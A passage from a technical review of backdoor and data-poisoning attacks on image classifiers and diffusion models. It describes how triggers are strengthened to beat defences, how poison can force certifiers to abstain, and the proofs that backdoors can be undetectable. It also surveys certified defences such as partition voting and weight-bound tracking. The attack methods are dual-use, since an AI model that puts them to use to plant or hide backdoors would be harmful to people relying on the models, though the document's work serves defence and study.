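Adversarial training of the classifier worked much better at first. A ResNet-50 trained this way mislabelled 22.2 per cent of triggered images and 19.8 per cent of clean ones, so the trigger had almost no effect. However, clean accuracy fell from about 89 per cent to 80.2 per cent. The protection also weakened once the attacker prepared for it. Li, Pang and colleagues computed a new trigger against an adversarially trained substitute and strengthened it by raising the mixing weight, for example from 0.05 to 0.2. Error rates on triggered images then ranged from 49.5 to 61.7 per cent across four classifiers. At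 a weight of 0.2, the trigger can change a pixel by up to 51 brightness levels, so a person is more likely to notice it.

Elijah, an existing defence for diffusion models, reconstructs a possible trigger and checks whether it makes the model's outputs unusually alike. Li, Pang and colleagues argue, without giving measurements, that Elijah would miss DIFF2 because it is designed to detect triggers that sit in the random noise from which a model generates pictures and that produce one fixed output.

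They also designed a test specifically for DIFF2. The defender adds so much noise to clean images that almost nothing of them remains, uses the diffusion model to turn the noise back into images, and classifies the results. At this noise level, clean and triggered images are nearly indistinguishable, so an altered model may produce images that contain the trigger. If the trigger leads to one target label, many of the generated images will get that label.

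The test measures this with the entropy of the labels, which is highest when all labels are equally common. With ten classes, the maximum is ln 10, or about 2.30. If 80% of the pictures had the same label and the other nine classes shared the rest equally, the entropy would be about 0.94.

Li, Pang and colleagues compared ten normal and ten altered models, with five trials of 100 images each. The test clearly separated the altered models from the normal ones when the attack had a target label, but the results for untargeted attacks overlapped significantly with those for normal models. Their attack on certification was untargeted, so the test is weakest against the kind of attack that a smoothing system would need it to detect.

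### What simple checks can catch

Measuring certified robustness class by class can expose poison aimed at one class, such as the altered ship images, but not a trigger. A developer can look for a trigger by pasting patches onto test images and certifying the results. This would work well against the trigger used on MNIST. A 4 × 4 square fits into a 28 × 28 image in 625 positions. Trying a white square in each position on 20 images takes 12,500 certifications, or about 42 minutes at the 0.2 seconds per image that Deshmukh and colleagues measured. In the network from the pruning test, about 17 of the 20 images would normally receive certificates, but only about three would with the square in the trigger's position. A patch that covers part of the digit can also prevent certification in a clean network, so the developer needs a network trained on trusted data for comparison.

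The search becomes impractical if the developer does not know what the patch looks like. If each of its 16 pixels is either black or white, there are 65,536 possible patterns and about 41 million combinations of pattern and position. Testing them all on 20 images would take one machine about five years. There are far more possible faint patterns that cover the whole picture.

A guided search could cover more patterns. Neural Cleanse adjusts a pattern step by step until the label changes, and a defender could instead adjust it until the certifier's guaranteed lead disappears on many clean images at once. The direct attack already computes this lead in its training loss, so the calculation is feasible. Lorenz and colleagues do not report trying this search. Networks without a backdoor also have patterns that remove certificates, so the defender would have to judge whether the pattern found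 is suspiciously small.

After deployment, the operator can monitor the abstention rate. In the hypothetical system from the previous section, which receives 10,000 inputs a day, an alarm could sound when the daily number of abstentions is three standard deviations above normal. The table shows how many ordinary inputs would have to be replaced with triggered ones for the expected number of abstentions to reach that level. Lorenz and colleagues measured the rates used here on MNIST.

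| Attack and training | ε | Abstention, clean | Abstention, triggered | Triggered inputs a day to reach the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added data, ordinary training | 0.02 | 13.4% | 84.4% | 144 |
| Added data, certified training | 0.02 | 2.8% | 66.2% | 78 |
| Supplied model with correct labels | 0.05 | 5.9% | 100.0% | 75 |
| Added data, certified training | 0.05 | 5.2% | 6.4% | 5,550 |

With ordinary training, the attack needed about 225 triggered inputs a day to exhaust the reviewers, and the alarm would go off before then. With certified training at ε = 0.02 and a review team cut to match, the attack needed only 53 a day, fewer than the 78 needed to set off the daily alarm. A weekly count would help, because at 53 a day the attack adds about 235 cases a week, more than five standard deviations. These thresholds assume that ordinary traffic never changes, but real traffic varies with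 the weather, the season and the users, so a practical alarm would have to be less sensitive.

The alarm is nearly useless against the certified wrong digits in the last row, so people would have to check a random sample of the certified answers. If 5 per cent of inputs carried the trigger, the share of wrong answers would rise from about 1 per cent to about 5 per cent, and checking a sample of 500 each day would reveal the increase.

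Monitoring cannot detect a single forced abstention, such as one caused by a sticker that a car passes. But once an alarm sounds, the abstentions can help the operator find the trigger. With 144 triggered inputs among 10,000, the white square appears in 1.4 per cent of all images but in about 8 per cent of those on which the model abstained. An average of those images would show a faint grey square in a corner that is normally black. The operator could then filter out the trigger, or add it to training images with correct labels and retrain.

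### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors cannot be found by any such search. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a malicious trainer who delivers a network and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can slightly change any input so that the network labels it differently. They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

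What can be proved about detecting a backdoor depends on what the tester can see. If the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs, a trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor with any training method. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

For a tester who can also read all the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues prove the result for only two simple kinds of network. One has a first layer of random cosine functions, called random Fourier features, and training sets only its output layer. The other is a ReLU network with a single hidden layer of random weights. The proofs assume that certain problems are hard on average or in the worst case, such as finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions) or finding a hidden group of fully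 connected points in a random graph. The trainer can plant the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, while using the agreed algorithm and data.

Two papers from 2026 extend the theory to deeper networks. Choudhary and colleagues claim to prove that a backdoor can be hidden in pretrained image classifiers with many layers, even from testers who can read the weights. They compare the backdoored network with a version of the clean network that has random noise added to its weights. The clean network's margins must be wide enough that this noise does not change the labels it assigns.

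*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger kind of undetectability, in which even unlimited computing power gives the tester almost no advantage. The result requires that the inputs be whole numbers from a limited range, that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses them, and that the later layers not stretch or shrink distances too much. This backdoor makes the outputs for two distant inputs almost identical, whereas a certifier rules out the opposite problem, where two nearby inputs get different labels.

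### What this means for certifiers

Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. Suppose a training method normally produces robust networks, but a malicious trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor that gives every input an adversarial example within ε. A sound certifier would then issue no certificates for the backdoored network.

Suppose the same certifier is also efficient and certifies 60 per cent of inputs on honest networks. If a customer ran it on ten random inputs, an honest network would receive at least one certificate 99.99 per cent of the time, while a planted network would never receive any. The certifier would then be an efficient test for the backdoor, which contradicts the assumption that no such test exists. Any sound and efficient certifier must therefore abstain on almost every input to the honest networks too,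 even though their predictions are robust.

Conversely, wherever an efficient certifier works well, its certificates rule out this kind of backdoor for the inputs they cover. On MNIST, Lorenz and colleagues certified 94.8 per cent of predictions at ε = 0.05 for networks with certified training and no backdoor. If a supplier planted a backdoor that gave every input an adversarial example within 0.05, the certified share would be zero and the customer would see it at once. Results for one size of network cannot disprove undetectability, though, because it describes what happens as networks grow.

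These papers do not prove the premises of the argument for certified training. The result for testers who see only outputs covers every training method, but it does not apply to a bound-based certifier, which reads the weights. The full-access proof for random Fourier features allows any method of training the output layer, including methods designed for certifiable robustness. But the argument also needs the honest networks to be robust, and Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

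If that search succeeds on planted networks, it must succeed about as often on honest ones, since otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. The honest networks are then not robust at that distance either, so a sound certifier would have to abstain on them even if backdoors did not exist. The proof by Choudhary and colleagues does not supply the missing premise, because their margin condition protects labels against noise in the weights rather than changes to the input.

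A trigger larger than ε is harder to deal with because the certifier can succeed on clean images whether or not the network has a backdoor, as it did in the experiments of Lorenz and colleagues. If someone built an undetectable backdoor of this kind for certified training, the guided search for patterns would fail along with every other efficient test, but none of the three theoretical papers constructs a backdoor meant to remove certificates. An attacker who can only add training data is probably easier to catch. Goldwasser and colleagues note that statistical methods for finding traces of poisoned data suggest that such attacks would not be undetectable.

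### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. The customer could, for example, require a cryptographic proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, which the customer could supply. Such a proof does not help much when the customer is paying for the trainer's expertise and has no procedure to prescribe.

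Further training on trusted data is simpler but unreliable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes its weights. A customer would notice that the weights were not changing, but would still need another way to remove the backdoor. In experiments by Choudhary and colleagues, fine-tuning weakened the backdoor only in some settings.

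Randomised smoothing can also neutralise a backdoor if the noise is large compared with the trigger, but more noise reduces accuracy. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger. The white square on MNIST changes 16 pixels from 0 to 1, so its ℓ2 length is 4. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, a certified radius of 4 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1.05, slightly more than the difference between black and white.

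## Guarantees that cover the training data

A developer who trains on other people's data can try to prove that no attacker within stated limits could have changed a prediction by tampering with that data. Such a proof does not require recognising a backdoor, and it holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

A certificate for a single input takes one trained network and covers every input in S(x). A training-data certificate takes one input and covers every network that the attacker could have caused the developer to train. Let D be the dataset the developer holds, f_D the network that results from training on it, and N(D) the set of all datasets that differ from D by no more than the attacker could have changed. The certificate proves that

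f_D′(x) = f_D(x) for every D′ in N(D).

If the attacker kept within the limits, the clean dataset is in N(D), so x gets the same label as it would have without the attack. That label may still be wrong, so *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "certified stable" predictions from "certified correct" ones, which also match the true label.

This kind of certificate can cover a trigger of any size if the system checks the input it receives. For example, if an image of a digit with a white square in the corner gets a certificate, a network trained on clean data would have given that same image the same label. A developer who has only clean test images needs a proof that also covers changes to the input.

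These guarantees also require the developer to run the training. If a supplier controls it, the attacker can interfere in ways that limits on the training data don't cover.

Proofs of this kind are harder than proofs about one input, because training passes many samples through the network many times. In *MIBP-Cert*, Lorenz and colleagues note that computing tight bounds on the trained weights is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even for small networks. Σ₂ᵖ-hard problems are thought to be harder than certifying one input exactly, which is NP-complete.

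### Voting over parts of the data

A poisoned sample can only affect models that train on it. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), a method by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, lets each sample reach only one model:

1. Assign every training sample to one of k parts with a hash, a fixed calculation on the sample itself. Adding a sample then cannot move the others.
2. Train one model on each part, with fixed random numbers.
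3. Let every model classify the input, and return the label with the most votes.

Inserting or removing one sample changes one model, and therefore at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, the label is safe against up to (v₁ − v₂)/2 insertions or removals if ties go to the winner, or (v₁ − v₂ − 1)/2 if they go to the runner-up, both rounded down.

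Suppose 50 models cast 32, 12 and 6 votes for three labels. Nine inserted samples can change the top two counts to 23 and 21. A tenth can tie them at 22, so the winning label is safe against nine or ten insertions, depending on how ties are broken. Replacing a sample counts as two changes, because it removes one sample and inserts another.

The attack on MNIST described earlier added 600 images, 1 per cent of the training set. Even a unanimous vote among 1,000 models tolerates at most 500 added images. With 1,200 models, each trained on only about 50 images, the vote would have to be unanimous and the tie-breaking rule would have to favour the winning class. With 3,000 models, the winning class needs a lead of about 1,200 votes, which allows some disagreement, but each model trains on only about 20 images, or two per digit.

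DPA works with any kind of model because it proves nothing about the inside of a network, but it requires training many models. Sosnin and colleagues cite an MNIST experiment with 3,000 models that took about 20 hours, while their own method computed its bounds in seconds. DPA still gave the stronger guarantee in every case they compared. The attacker in that comparison could only flip labels, so the results do not show how well DPA's vote would withstand 600 new images.

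### Bounding the weights during training

Another approach is to train one network while tracking every value its weights could have taken. In *FullCert*, Lorenz and colleagues replace each number in a training image with an interval of ±ε around it, then compute intervals for the outputs, the loss and the gradient. Each training step subtracts an interval of gradients from an interval of weights. The final intervals contain every network that the permitted datasets could have produced.

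The certifier classifies an input by passing it through these weight intervals. It can also replace the input with a perturbation set, so one proof covers both poisoned data and adversarial examples. Developers can use the result offline on a test set or online on each prediction.

As in the two-neuron example, interval arithmetic ignores how quantities depend on each other, and here the resulting error grows with every training step. For example, if a weight w lies between 1.0 and 1.2 and each step subtracts 0.1·w, the new weight is 0.9·w, which lies between 0.90 and 1.08. Interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of w in w − 0.1·w as unrelated and gives 1.0 − 0.12 = 0.88 to 1.2 − 0.10 = 1.10. After ten steps, the width of the true range has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.07, while the width of the computed range has grown to 0.52.

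This keeps the certified changes tiny. On the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, training from scratch gave a certified accuracy of 60 per cent at ε = 0.0001 for both training and test images. This ε is far smaller than one brightness level, so the guarantee covers no change that an ordinary image file could contain. On Two-Moons, an artificial set of points in two interleaving half circles, certified accuracy was 75 per cent at ε = 0.001. Starting from weights pretrained on 100 trusted samples improved both results.

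*FullCert* lets the attacker change every training image slightly. Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) can instead limit the attacker to n samples and allow larger changes to them, including complete replacement. For each training batch, it

1. bounds the network's outputs over all weights still possible
2. bounds the gradient that each sample could contribute
3. combines these into a bound on the average gradient, assuming the worst choice of n samples
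4. updates the weight intervals.

A replaced sample could have an enormous gradient, so the developer must clip each component of every sample's gradient to between −κ and κ during training. One replacement can then shift the batch's summed gradient for any weight by at most 2κ. With ten replacements in a batch of 1,000, κ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each weight can move by up to 0.002 in either direction per step from this cause alone. Over 500 steps this can add up to 1.0, which is large for a typical weight. Consistent with this, Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often require large batches or few passes through the data.

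The proof assumes that the initial weights, the order of the data and the training settings stay the same. It usually increases training time by less than a factor of two. The method has handled larger networks than *FullCert*, but in the largest image tests only the last layers were trained on suspect data. On retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues pretrained a network with two convolutional layers, then fine-tuned its final layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them from a new disease class. Once the attacker could mislabel 600 scans per batch, the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the network before fine-tuning. Allowing small changes to the pixels of about 500 scans (ε above 0.02) lowered it below that level.

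The same experiment included a backdoor test, in which the attacker could also alter the input after training. Changes of 0.009 to the test images brought the guaranteed accuracy below 50 per cent even when no training data was poisoned. The proof also takes the frozen layers as given, so it would not cover a backdoor in a downloaded feature extractor.

*MIBP-Cert* narrows the bounds by treating each training step as an exact optimisation problem. It finds the smallest and largest value that each weight could have after the step, which preserves the connection between w and 0.1·w in the example above. On Two-Moons at ε = 0.01, Lorenz and colleagues certified 81.4 per cent of test points as correct, compared with 71.5 per cent for *FullCert* and 69.0 per cent for an early version of AGT. On a breast cancer dataset at ε = 0.001, *MIBP-Cert* certified 94 per cent and *FullCert* 83 per cent.

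A network with m weights requires 2m such problems per training step, and each can be very slow to solve. In the first two steps of one test, the solver explored 4 branches with batches of 10 samples and ε = 0.01, but 174,552 with batches of 100 and ε = 0.1.

### Solving a whole training run

*MIBP-Cert* still loses information between steps, because it keeps only a range for each weight. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by writing the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Any solution the solver finds is a working attack, and any bound it proves is a valid guarantee. If the damage from the strongest attack found equals the proven bound, the developer knows exactly how much damage the worst attack can do.

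This makes the method complete as well as sound, though only for one choice of initial weights and data order. The models in the experiments had a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training samples. Within a one-hour limit, the solver found the worst attack that flips up to five labels among 100 artificial points. Trying every set of five labels would mean training about 75 million models. For six or more flips, the solver still gave a valid guarantee but could not prove that it was exact. The incomplete methods certified nothing in these settings, partly because one sample has so much influence in a small dataset.

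Exact bounds take much longer to compute than interval bounds, as an experiment in *Abstract Gradient Training* shows. For a model with ten weights and one flipped label among 128, interval bounds took 2.2 seconds and had a total width of 339.7. Solving the entire training run exactly took 54 minutes and reduced the width to 15.3.

### Smoothing over the training data

Randomised smoothing can protect against poisoned training data if the developer randomises the dataset along with the input. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* combines two ways of doing so. For each of many models, the developer

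1. draws a small random sample, or bag, from the training data
2. adds noise to the images in the bag and may replace some labels at random
3. trains a model on the result
4. lets the model classify a noisy copy of the input.

The system returns the most frequent label. The attacker has four separate limits: how many training samples they can corrupt, how far they can change each image, whether they can change labels, and how far they can alter the test input. They may replace samples but not insert or delete them.

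The certificate depends on how much the corrupted samples can shift the vote. Suppose 1 per cent of the data is corrupted and each bag holds 30 samples. The probability that a bag contains no corrupted sample is then 0.99³⁰, or 74 per cent. The attacker can influence at most the other 26 per cent of bags, so a label that leads by more than 52 percentage points is safe.

Noise helps because it hides small changes. If each corrupted image differs from the original by an ℓ2 length of at most 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a model can't always distinguish a corrupted image from a clean one. The total variation distance between the two noisy versions is 0.68, so a bag with one corrupted image counts as 0.68 of a bad bag. Averaged over all bags, the attacker can shift the vote by about 18 points, so a lead of 37 points is enough to guarantee the prediction. The framework also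 works with a wider family of distances between distributions, the f-divergences, which can give stronger certificates than this calculation.

The white square on MNIST has a length of 4. At this noise level, the distance rises above 0.9999, so the noise hides almost nothing and only the subsampling still helps. The MNIST experiments show the same effect at smaller sizes. The framework certified substantially more poison than subsampling alone when the change per image was limited to 1, but the advantage nearly disappeared at a limit of 2.

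On the digits 1 and 7, more than 45 per cent of test images had correct labels certified against a clean-label backdoor when 2 per cent of the training data was corrupted. The backdoor could make changes of length up to 1 in both training and test images. RAB, an earlier method that adds noise to the whole dataset without subsampling, gave no useful certificates when more than 0.5 per cent of the training data was corrupted. Randomising the labels helped only in tasks with two classes.

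These results required 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. In Li and colleagues' terms, the certificates are probabilistic, with a permitted error of 0.1 per cent, while those from DPA and the methods that bound the weights are deterministic.

Subsampling and partitioning have the same basic limit, because both keep most models clean by training each one on few images. If 600 of 60,000 images are poisoned, splitting the training set into 2,000 parts of 30 images and training one model on each leaves at least 70 per cent of the models clean, close to the 74 per cent of clean bags above. With either method, each model has to learn ten digits from about 30 images.

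### Do the guarantees cover the attack on certifiers?

The table compares each method with the indirect attack on MNIST.

| Method | Changes covered | Largest tests | Fit to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | Any inserted or removed samples | 3,000 models on MNIST, with flipped labels | Right kind of change, but 600 images require at least 1,200 parts |
| *FullCert* | Small changes to every image | Two MNIST digits | None: covers neither new images nor new labels |
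| AGT | Bounded changes, removal or replacement of n samples | Steering network with four convolutional layers, of which only the dense layers were fine-tuned | Possible through removal, but untested |
| *MIBP-Cert* | Changes described by linear, bilinear or logical rules | Two-layer networks on small tables | No insertions, and far too small |
| Exact certification | Bounded changes or replacement of n samples | Linear models with up to 320 samples | No insertions, and far too small |
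| f-divergence framework | Replacement of a set number of samples, within limits | 10,000 models on MNIST, 1,000 on CIFAR-10 | Covers similar shares of poison, but as replacements |

The removal model in AGT also fits attacks that insert images into the training data. A developer who holds a poisoned dataset would get the clean one by deleting the attacker's images. If no deletion of up to 600 samples could change a prediction, then 600 inserted images did not determine it. Sosnin and colleagues designed this model to handle requests from people who want a company to delete their data, and do not report using it against inserted poison. In their comparison on Two-Moons, it gave the tightest bounds of the four types of change they tried. It is unknown whether those bounds would still be useful for 600 deletions from MNIST.

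Most of these certificates protect only the label. They would prevent the wrong labels that the indirect attack causes, but poison that only shrinks the margin could still make the system abstain.

### The missing bound on abstention

To protect availability, a proof must cover the input certifier's result as well as the label. Write C_D′(x) for the certifier's output on the network trained on D′. The developer then needs

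C_D′(x) = 1 for every D′ in N(D).

For triggered inputs, this must hold at t(x) for every trigger t the attacker might use. Apart from sampling error, the attacker could then use those triggers to force an abstention rate no higher than the share of test images for which the proof fails.

None of the papers above measures such a limit. *MIBP-Cert* lists abstention among the properties its method could prove, but its experiments concern only correct labels. The "denial of service" in the exact certification paper is a different attack, in which poisoned data prevents training from converging.

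*FullCert* comes closest. When its combined certificate succeeds on x, every network in the family gives every input in S(x) the same label. A complete certifier could therefore certify x on any of these networks. So could an ordinary interval certifier, because its bounds for one network always lie inside the bounds *FullCert* computes for the whole family. The permitted poison therefore could not have made an interval certifier abstain on x. This guarantee covers only tiny changes to the training images, and the developer would have to check triggered inputs separately, since adding a white square moves an input far outside S(x).

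An attacker can also target a training-data certificate itself. Suppose a system that uses DPA answers only when the vote tolerates n insertions, and an attacker has already inserted n poisoned samples. These can narrow the vote gap by 2n, and certification requires a remaining gap of at least 2n, so the clean models must start with a gap of about 4n to guarantee an answer. In the example with 32, 12 and 6 votes, the label is safe against nine or ten insertions, but an attacker may be able to force an abstention with five or six. The 2ε condition for single inputs involves the same doubling.

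One could combine voting with input certificates by running an input certifier on each of the 50 models. If 32 of them certify label A, then every input within ε gets at least 32 votes for A and at most 18 for any other label. Six insertions could reduce this to 26 against 24, so A would still win and the combined guarantee holds for six insertions. If the clean models would have produced those 32 certificates, three insertions cannot force an abstention, because at least 29 certificates would remain, which is enough to tolerate three insertions.

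This argument also covers triggered inputs, provided that the clean models would certify them. Networks trained without the attack, using certified training, certified 94.8 per cent of triggered MNIST images at ε = 0.05, but each had the full training set, whereas each model here would have only a fiftieth of it. At 0.2 seconds per certificate, checking 50 models would take about ten seconds per image. None of the papers above tests this combination, and the protection covers only three samples, far fewer than the 600 in the attack.

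Requiring a training-data certificate also causes abstentions. On a health survey with 714 respondents, *MIBP-Cert* found no certificate for 1.4 per cent of test cases when missing answers about mental health could take any value, and for 8.5 per cent when respondents might have overstated their mental health. In the overstatement case, if an input certifier also failed on 5 per cent of ordinary cases, a system that requires both certificates would abstain on 8.5 to 13.5 per cent, depending on how much the failures overlap. *FullCert*, tested on two MNIST digits, did not prove a correct label for about 40 per cent of test images.

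Poison beyond the stated limits could raise these rates further. If an attacker adds 600 images to MNIST and the developer splits the data into 50 parts, each part receives about 12, which is again 1 per cent of its images. If 12 are enough to plant the backdoor in each model, the votes on a triggered digit would scatter across the labels, no label would have a safe lead, and the system would abstain. The experiments on single networks do not show whether 12 are enough.
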